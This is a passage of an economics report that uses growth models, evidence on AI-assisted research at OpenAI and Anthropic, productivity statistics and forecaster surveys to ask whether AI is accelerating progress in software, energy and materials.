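The memory shortage is a check on the third estimate. It began around the end of 2025, and forecasts of its end range from late 2027 to about 2030. The industry therefore seems to need two to four years or more to catch up with demand, even when prices are high and the technology is familiar.

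The loop through power and memory could therefore complete about two to five cycles between 2026 and 2036, while the loop through new materials probably wouldn't complete one. If each cycle took four years and added 5% to the supply of computing, the loop would add about 1.2% a year. For comparison, the IEA expects five large technology companies to increase their investment, mostly in data centres, by 75% in 2026. For now, the supply of computing depends much more on these companies' spending than on discoveries made with AI. Extra computing also helps materials research less than it helps software, because materials research needs furnaces too.

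## Could the gains compound before AGI?

Gains from AI compound if better technology leads to more research and that research produces the next improvement faster than the last one. In energy and materials, this effect looks too weak to keep progress accelerating while people still do most of the work. AI software is the most likely exception, because AI agents already do some of the research that improves them.

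### What extra research does to growth

Economists often describe technological progress with this equation:

growth of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and θ sets the basic pace. λ determines the returns to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly repeat each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Such models are called semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows.

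With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3.1 for the US economy. Each 1% improvement in technology then makes the next one about 3.1% harder. If research effort doubles once, growth doubles at first, but the better technology becomes, the harder it is to improve. Growth is back at its old rate once technology is

2^(λ/β) = 2^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.25

times as good as it would have been. Doubling the number of researchers for good therefore produces a level effect of about 25%.

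Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing:

long-run growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of S

US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 4.5% a year. Dividing that rate by a β of 3.1 gives technology growth of about 1.5% a year, roughly the actual US rate. This isn't an independent check, because the estimate of β comes from the same history. The table shows the growth rate of technology in four illustrative cases, all with λ = 1 and β = 3.1.

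| Research effort | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 4.5% a year | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Doubles once, then grows by 4.5% a year | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Grows by 9% a year from now on | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Grows by 4.5% in the first year, then 0.45 points faster each year | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

The second row shows what would happen if an AI tool doubled every researcher's productivity and then never improved. The tool's effect on growth fades so slowly that after ten years growth is about the same as in the third row, where the gain is permanent. Growth keeps accelerating only in the last row, where research effort has to grow faster every year.

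### When one gain pays for the next

Research effort could grow that fast if technology itself supplied it. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by f%, because AI gets better or because a richer economy can afford more research. S is then proportional to A^f, and the equation becomes

growth of A = constant × A^(λf − β)

The strength of the loop is λf ÷ β. If it is greater than one, every improvement raises the growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is less than one, growth slows as technology improves, unless more people go into research.

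By a rough calculation, the economy as a whole is a long way from that point. If capital earns a third of all income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.5%, because people invest part of the gain in new equipment. If research receives a fixed share of output and machines do a third of the research, research effort then rises by about 0.5%, so the strength of the loop is 0.5 ÷ 3.1, or 0.16. Each gain leads to another about a sixth as large, so a 10% improvement ends up as about 12%.

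Even if machines did all the research, the strength would be only about 0.5. To raise it above one, machines would also have to take over so much ordinary production that capital's share of income rose above two-thirds. The calculation assumes that AI improves no faster than other technology, but lately it has improved faster.

The starting speed matters too. If λf exceeds β, the equation gives infinite technology after a time of

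1 ÷ ((λf − β) × current growth rate)

If λf exceeds β by 0.5, that takes 100 years for a technology improving by 2% a year, but only two years for one improving by 100% a year. So a loop through AI software could finish long before one through power stations made much difference.

### Three technologies that help one another

A feedback loop can also run through several technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Some of the feedback is technological, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and some is economic, because higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together are stronger than diminishing returns to ideas.

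The table shows a simplified version with three technologies. It gives illustrative figures for how much a 1% improvement in each technology adds to all three in the next round, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

| A 1% improvement in | AI software | Computer hardware | Other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | +0.8% | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| Computer hardware | +0.3% | +0.5% | +0.1% |
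| Other technology | +0.1% | +0.1% | +0.2% |

No technology in the table can explode on its own, because a 1% gain in any of them leads to a further gain of less than 1% in that same technology. In software, a 1% gain leads to further gains of 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, which add up to 5% with the original 1%.

Software and hardware together come close to explosive growth. The 5% gain in software adds 1.5% to hardware, hardware's effect on itself doubles that to 3%, and better hardware then adds 0.9% to software. The original 1% gain in software has therefore produced a further gain of 0.9%, so the gains eventually die out. Adding the third technology strengthens each of these effects a little and raises the further gain to about 1.07%. Each round of gains is then larger than the last, so growth becomes explosive even though the third technology is the weakest of the three.

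In symbols, each entry in the table is

c_ij = λ_i · f_ij ÷ β_i

where f_ij is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology j raises research effort in technology i. For two technologies that cannot explode alone, growth is explosive if

c_12 · c_21 > (1 − c_11) · (1 − c_22)

For any number of technologies, the gains compound only if the largest eigenvalue of the table exceeds one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the gains grow each round once they settle into a steady pattern.

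The links get stronger as AI automates more research tasks. If AI does 5% of the tasks in materials science, doubling its capability multiplies research effort there by 2^0.05, an increase of about 3.5%. If AI does half of the tasks, the same doubling raises effort by 41%. Both figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that more work on one task can make up reasonably well for less on another.

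Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and within six years the model reached a singularity, a date at which its equations give infinite growth. A real economy would first hit some limit outside the model, such as the supply of power and memory chips, so the result is better read as very fast growth up to that limit.

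With only 5% automation elsewhere, most of the acceleration must begin with software and the revenue it generates. Energy and materials research would speed up as a result, but would do little to start the acceleration.

### Is this still before AGI?

The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, which is a very demanding assumption. Software research includes choosing problems, judging which results to trust, and deciding which ideas are worth an expensive training run. An AI that did all of this as well as skilled people would have much of what AGI requires. But it might still be unable to plan a chemistry experiment or assess a magnet design, and people would do 95% of the research in other sectors. So the start of the simulation could count as "before AGI".

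An AI that could do all software research probably would not stay poor at chemistry for six years, because it could work on its own weaknesses. The acceleration might begin before AGI, but most of it would come afterwards.

Nearly full automation would not have the same effect as full automation if the remaining tasks were essential. In Benjamin Jones's model of a single field, machines that take over 90% of people's tasks speed up progress enormously, but only up to a limit. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. Even if the company meets that goal, people may still do an essential part of the work.

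### The last essential tasks

Jones and Tonetti also expect acceleration, but a much slower one. In their model, a company gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than a worker. The switch saves nothing at first because the two cost the same, but it produces gains later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity.

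For example, suppose that on the day of the switch, a task costs $10 whether a machine or a worker does it. If the machine's productivity grows 3% a year faster than the worker's, and wages and machine prices stay the same, 20 years later the task would cost about $5.50 by machine and still $10 by hand.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. About 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would not have occurred. This suggests that, in materials research, a better program for predicting crystals is worth less than AI that takes over a new task, such as working out what a furnace has produced.

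The 87% depends on estimates of which tasks businesses automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this step "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change.

Their simulations of the future include a loop that they call a flywheel, in which automation leads to more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. They ran it with two sets of assumptions:

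- If AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

The first case is an acceleration, but few people would notice it. If growth rose steadily from 2% in 2026 to 2.5% in 2075, incomes would end up about 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

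The explosion happens only when machines take over the last essential tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-half and people produce as much as before at every task they still do, unlimited output at 90% of tasks makes total output ten times as large. Unlimited output at 99% of tasks makes it 100 times as large, and total output becomes infinite only at 100%.

### Why one paper gives six years and the other more than thirty

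The two papers disagree mainly about how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues start from fully automated software research and ask what follows. Jones and Tonetti assume that companies automate each task only when a machine can do it cheaply enough, and they base the pace on history. Even in their faster case, the wait is more than 30 years because the remaining tasks have to be automated first.

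They also use different evidence. Davidson and colleagues rely on trends in AI, which has improved very quickly for a few years. Jones and Tonetti have about 70 years of data on American business, including factories and farms, but almost all of it predates today's AI agents.

Both papers allow for bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti build their model around essential tasks, while Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. They therefore disagree more about how long essential tasks will remain bottlenecks than about whether these tasks slow growth.

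For AI software, recent trends are probably the better guide. Agents can already attempt most of the tasks, and companies can copy a new skill to every agent at once. For energy and materials, the slower history is more relevant because companies have to build and install machines before automating work in a furnace room or a pilot plant. A software explosion could shorten that process, but Davidson and colleagues' simulation does not show by how much, because it sets the level of automation outside software in advance.

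Past automation also gives some reason to doubt that acceleration is inevitable. Jones and Tonetti build on work by Benjamin Jones and Liu, which showed how growth can stay steady through a long period of automation. Automating a new task raises the share of spending that goes to machines, while better and cheaper machines lower it, and the two effects can cancel out. If AI follows this pattern, companies could automate one task after another for decades without growth speeding up.

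### Tools compared with agents

Sytsma estimated growth from 2025 to 2045 in his "Tool World" and "Agent World" by running a growth model many times with different assumptions. AI tools added an average of 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Annual growth was an average of 3.8 points higher with autonomous agents than with tools, or 2.6 points higher in the median comparison.

Sytsma acknowledges that the size of this gap follows partly from how he defines the two worlds. In Tool World, AI can make researchers more productive but can never replace them, so the growth of the human population limits progress. Tools raise S in the growth equation but do not make it keep growing faster, so they mainly produce a level effect. In Agent World, companies can turn computing power into additional researchers. The definition therefore includes a loop in which higher output buys more computing power,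 which supplies more researchers.

The model is more informative about what makes the loop strong. The best predictors of the gap between the worlds were how many agents a given amount of computing power could run and how much of its income the economy invested in computing. Tools did better than agents in about 2% of the simulations, always because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, their growth advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Partial replacement brought much smaller gains.

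A few extreme simulations also raise the averages. An extra 3.8 percentage points of growth a year for 20 years would make an economy about twice as large as it would otherwise be, yet the average Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large as its Tool World counterpart by 2045. In some simulations, the Agent World economy was thousands of times larger or more, so the median is a better guide to a typical outcome.

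Agent World represents AGI, so most of its extra growth would come after AGI arrives. With today's mix of tools and agents, the model suggests that gains will stay modest until agents do most of the research.

### Forecasts without a loop

Some economists leave the loop out and add up what existing AI can save. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who disowned the MIT materials study, did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of each by about 14%:

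0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.6%

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel replied that some of his inputs were too low, and using different inputs, they got about 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. At that rate, the economy would be about 7% more productive after ten years, instead of less than 1%.

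Aghion and Bunel have a good case, because Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often needs special cameras and a custom-built model. A language model can start on a new office task with far less preparation. Both estimates also date from 2024, before agents could do hours of work unaided.

Even the higher estimate is a one-time gain spread over a decade, not a lasting rise in the growth rate. Both calculations include only cost savings on existing tasks, so, like Hulten's theorem, they leave out new products. They also leave out the feedback from better technology to research, so they can't show whether gains will compound.

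### How far the software loop has come

Research at AI companies gives some evidence about the first part of the loop. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, to 46%, between March and October 2026. But OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If the researchers had learned to hand over easier tasks, the success rate would have risen even without any improvement in the agents.

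A research project also contains many tasks. If an agent had to complete five in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, it would finish the project unaided only about 2% of the time. In practice, people step in when an agent gets stuck. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July.

The agents were uneven across tasks and did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The same happens in Jones and Tonetti's model.

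Even so, use of the agents is growing quickly. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median was $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Part of the increase came from a move to more expensive models, so these figures overstate the growth in useful work.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer, according to EconoTimes, was 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, and people are often poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, but the answer suggests a useful boost well short of full automation.

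Computing power is another limit. In August OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model, and the computing power they used for such models fell by 59% in a week. They quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had more experiments to run than their chips could handle. AI that suggests more experiments does not relieve that shortage, although it could help people choose better ones.

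METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

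If AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's increase from one to two times its old pace, the company would have been working at about 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That happens to match the figure from OpenAI's survey, though the two figures measure different things.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

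METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

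A single doubling of speed is still not evidence of an explosion. If AI has raised research effort only once, the growth equation predicts that progress will slow again as the easy improvements run out. If the loop's strength is above one, progress should keep accelerating even without extra staff or faster growth in computing power. Telling these cases apart will take several more measurements made in the same way, which may be difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities in question are getting harder to measure.

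## Do the statistics show faster progress yet?

The statistics do not yet show that AI has sped up progress in energy, materials, food or water. Solar panel and battery prices have fallen sharply since 2023, but much of the fall came from overproduction and cheap lithium. American workers are producing more per hour, mainly because companies have bought more equipment and are using it more intensively. Most discoveries made with AI are also too recent to affect these figures.

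### Solar panels and batteries

Spot prices for solar panels fell by almost half in 2023, according to the IEA, compared with a long-run decline of about 10% a year. The main cause was a glut. By the end of 2024 the world's factories could make about twice as many panels as people were buying, and many Chinese manufacturers were selling at a loss.

A price includes the manufacturer's profit or loss, so it can fall much faster than the cost of production. Suppose a solar panel costs 20 cents per watt to make and sells for 22. A year later it costs 18 cents to make, but competition forces the price down to 15. The price has fallen by 32% and the cost by only 10%. Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. In January 2026, for example, China announced it would end a tax rebate on exported panels from April.

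Efficiency, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity, is a better guide to research because a glut of panels doesn't affect it. New commercial panels have gained roughly half a percentage point a year for about a decade, with no obvious jump since 2023. Laboratory records should reveal a change sooner. For cells with a perovskite layer on top of silicon, the record rose from about 29% in early 2020 to 33.9% in late 2023, then to 34.85% by April 2025. That is about 1.2 points a year in the first period and 0.7 in the second. Gains usually get smaller as a technology nears its physical limits, so the slowdown is not evidence against AI, but neither measure shows an acceleration.

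Battery packs cost an average of $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to annual surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF. Prices fell by an average of 12% a year from 2023 to 2025, or about 14% after inflation. Between 2010 and 2024, they fell by at least 15% a year.

Cheaper lithium probably explains a large part of the recent fall in battery prices. The average price of lithium carbonate dropped from roughly $70 a kilogram in 2022 to $12 in 2024, and a battery needs about 0.6 kg per kilowatt-hour. At those prices the saving would be about $35 per kilowatt-hour, almost the entire fall in pack prices from $151 in 2022 to $115 in 2024. The true saving was smaller because many manufacturers had long-term contracts and never paid the peak price.

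### Harvests and fresh water

American corn yields rose from 177.3 bushels per acre in 2023 to 179.3 in 2024 and 186.5 in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The average gain was 4.6 bushels a year, more than twice the usual gain of about 2. But yields had barely risen between 2017 and 2023, and the 2025 yield was only about 3% above the department's trend.

Three harvests are far too few to detect a new trend. Suppose the weather typically moves the national yield 8 bushels above or below its trend. The standard error of a trend fitted to three harvests is then about 5.7 bushels a year, so an extra 2 bushels a year would be too small to detect. With ten harvests the standard error falls to 0.9, and a doubling of the trend would probably be detectable.

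Data on desalination are even scarcer, because each large plant has its own contract. The winning price for the Taweelah plant in Abu Dhabi was about $0.49 per cubic metre in 2019, and in 2023 Dubai agreed to pay about $0.37 for water from its Hassyan plant. These prices depend on interest rates and the cost of electricity as well as on membranes, so two contracts can't show how fast the technology is improving.

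Nobody appears to have traced any of these changes to AI, and the products' history makes a large contribution unlikely. TOPCon, the cell design that took over the solar market in 2023 and 2024, came from a German laboratory about ten years earlier. About half of electric car batteries now use the lithium iron phosphate electrode, which chemists described in 1997. AI may have helped factories make these products more efficiently, but price data alone can't separate that from other improvements.

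### American productivity

The main economy-wide measures are total factor productivity (TFP) and labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. The annual figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and, for 2023, from two series in the FRED database, both called *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

| Period | Growth of labour productivity, % a year | Growth of TFP, % a year |
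|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Both measures have grown faster since 2019 than in the previous 12 years, but those 12 years were unusually weak. TFP growth since 2019 is close to its average of 0.9% since 1987. It also slowed in 2025, when many companies were adopting AI.

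Labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest rate since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rates for the first two quarters were 0.3% and 2.1%, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Productivity in the third quarter was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

The first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Revisions can also lower an estimate. *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 2.8% to 1.8%, and statisticians later lowered it to 1.6%.

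The surge does not extend to manufacturing. Manufacturing output per hour was 0.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. BLS reported in June 2026 that total factor productivity fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023. If better materials and cheaper energy were already raising productivity across the economy, factories would be one of the first places to look for the effect.

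The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series adjusts for how hard people work and how many hours machines run, because a company that runs its machines longer produces more without any new technology. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP rose by 1.1% before the adjustment and fell by 0.4% after it. The adjustment is only an estimate, so technology probably did not get worse, but the figures show no sign of a burst of innovation.

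### Competing explanations

One explanation for the stronger labour productivity is recovery from the pandemic. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, takes this view in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026). He argues that productivity growth has returned to near its average since the Second World War, largely because companies facing higher costs invested in many kinds of automation, including AI. He doubts that growth from such investment will last.

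A second explanation is investment more generally, including spending on data centres. New equipment raises output per hour but does not by itself raise TFP. In *SF FedViews* (2026), Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, compares the period since early 2023 with 2005 to 2022. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. More capital, and heavier use of capital and workers, account for roughly 0.6 percentage points of that increase. Better technology, measured by TFP, accounts for only 0.2 points, with TFP growth rising from 0.5% to 0.7% a year. TFP grew by 2% a year during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

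People may also be getting more done because they use AI at work. For example, if half of all work involves AI and people finish that half 4% faster, the economy saves 2% of its working hours. Over three years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, provided people used the saved time to produce more. Li finds little sign of such an effect when she compares industries. Of the four sectors that use AI most, professional services have contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education have not.

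Of the explanations for the productivity growth of 2023 to 2026, faster innovation has the least support so far. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues contrast inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity once as people adopted it, with the microscope, which had a longer-lasting effect because it made research more efficient. They conclude from evidence such as patents and case studies that generative AI is partly like the microscope. That is a reason to expect more innovation later, but it does not show that innovation caused the recent growth.

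Economists may not recognise a productivity boom until it is well under way. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of high growth. For the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labour productivity but 21% based on TFP. The results were similarly mixed when the researchers used only data up to 1997, although a boom had already begun by then. Musalem's staff, using another method, put the chance at 25% in early 2026. All these estimates came before the surge in the third quarter.

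### Why a real effect could be missing from the data

The simplest reason the statistics would not show faster progress yet is that discoveries take years to become products. A material discovered in 2024 would first go on sale in 2034 if development took 10 years, or in 2044 if it took 20. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each year's total factor productivity the following March, so the first figures to include the material would appear in 2035 or 2045.

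Even then, its effect would be too small to see in the national statistics. Suppose the material earns $300 million in its first year in a $30 trillion economy and makes its industry 10% more productive. By Hulten's theorem, national TFP would rise by 0.0001%, while the published figures are rounded to the nearest 0.1%. If the material then needed another 20 years to reach the mass market, as energy technologies have on average, most of the benefit would arrive in the 2050s or 2060s. Weak TFP growth in 2025 is therefore almost no evidence about the value of materials that AI found in 2024. For the same reason, those materials cannot have caused the productivity surge of 2026.

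A second reason is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues described in 2021. Before a company can benefit from a new technology, it has to train its staff, reorganise their work and write new software. Statisticians count the hours this takes but miss much of the value it creates. The table follows an imaginary company with 100 workers.

| Stage | Workers making products | Products made | Measured output per worker |
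|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Reorganising around AI | 90 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 115 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% during the reorganisation, although the other ten workers are doing useful work. It then jumps by 28%, which overstates the later gain because part of the jump is the return on that earlier, uncounted work. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

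Across the whole economy, the J-curve lowers measured growth only while companies put a rising share of their effort into such projects. If that share rose from zero to 1% of all work over three years, it would hide about a third of a percentage point of growth a year. That could conceal a modest effect from AI, but not a large one. The J-curve is also hard to test now, because any disappointing figure could be attributed to the dip. If measured productivity still hasn't risen several years after companies finish reorganising, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation.

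Statisticians can also miss improvements in quality. To calculate real output, they divide sales by a price index. If a new battery costs the same as the old one but lasts twice as long, the index should fall, because buyers are getting more for their money. If the quality-adjusted price of batteries falls by 10% a year but the index falls by only 4%, measured growth in battery output will be about 6 percentage points too low. But if batteries account for 0.5% of GDP, measured GDP growth will be only 0.03 points too low. Price indices also missed quality gains before AI, so they can hide an acceleration only if they now miss more than they used to.

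### What forecasters expect

The most detailed recent survey is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants gave their best guess of annual TFP growth over the five years to 2030 and to 2050, first overall and then for three scenarios of how capable AI would be by 2030:

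- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can, for example, review scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student.
- In the moderate scenario, autonomous laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can reduce years of research to months or days.

| Scenario | Probability, according to economists | TFP growth by 2030 | TFP growth by 2050 |
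|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Moderate | 47% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Rapid | 14% | 2.0% | 2.2–2.5% |
| Overall forecast | – | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The growth rates are the economists' median forecasts, except for the rapid scenario in 2050, where the range covers the medians of all the groups. The moderate scenario is the most relevant to the period before AGI, since the rapid one comes close to AGI. In the moderate scenario, the economists expected growth in 2030 to be only about half a percentage point above its recent rate of 1%.

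The economists mostly agreed about TFP growth in 2030, with the middle half of their overall forecasts running from 1.0% to 1.5%. For 2050, the middle half of the AI specialists' forecasts ran from 1.0% to 2.5%, while the median superforecaster expected no acceleration. These ranges reflect disagreement among forecasters rather than each person's uncertainty, because the TFP question asked only for a best guess. For GDP growth, participants also gave a range. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% chance of it being between 1% and 7%.

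The economists expected modest growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. Some pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population or trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists agreed that AI could add most to growth by speeding up research and development. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

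Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference. The survey also closed before most of the AI advances of 2026, so some participants might now give higher probabilities to the faster scenarios.

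Forecasts from economic models vary more widely. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, and an OECD forecast that it will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. The OECD's range would make workers there about 4% to 14% more productive after ten years.

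The survey's 2030 forecasts will be the first that anyone can check. TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, so it would have to grow by an average of 1.3% a year over the next four years to match the economists' forecast average of 1.2%.
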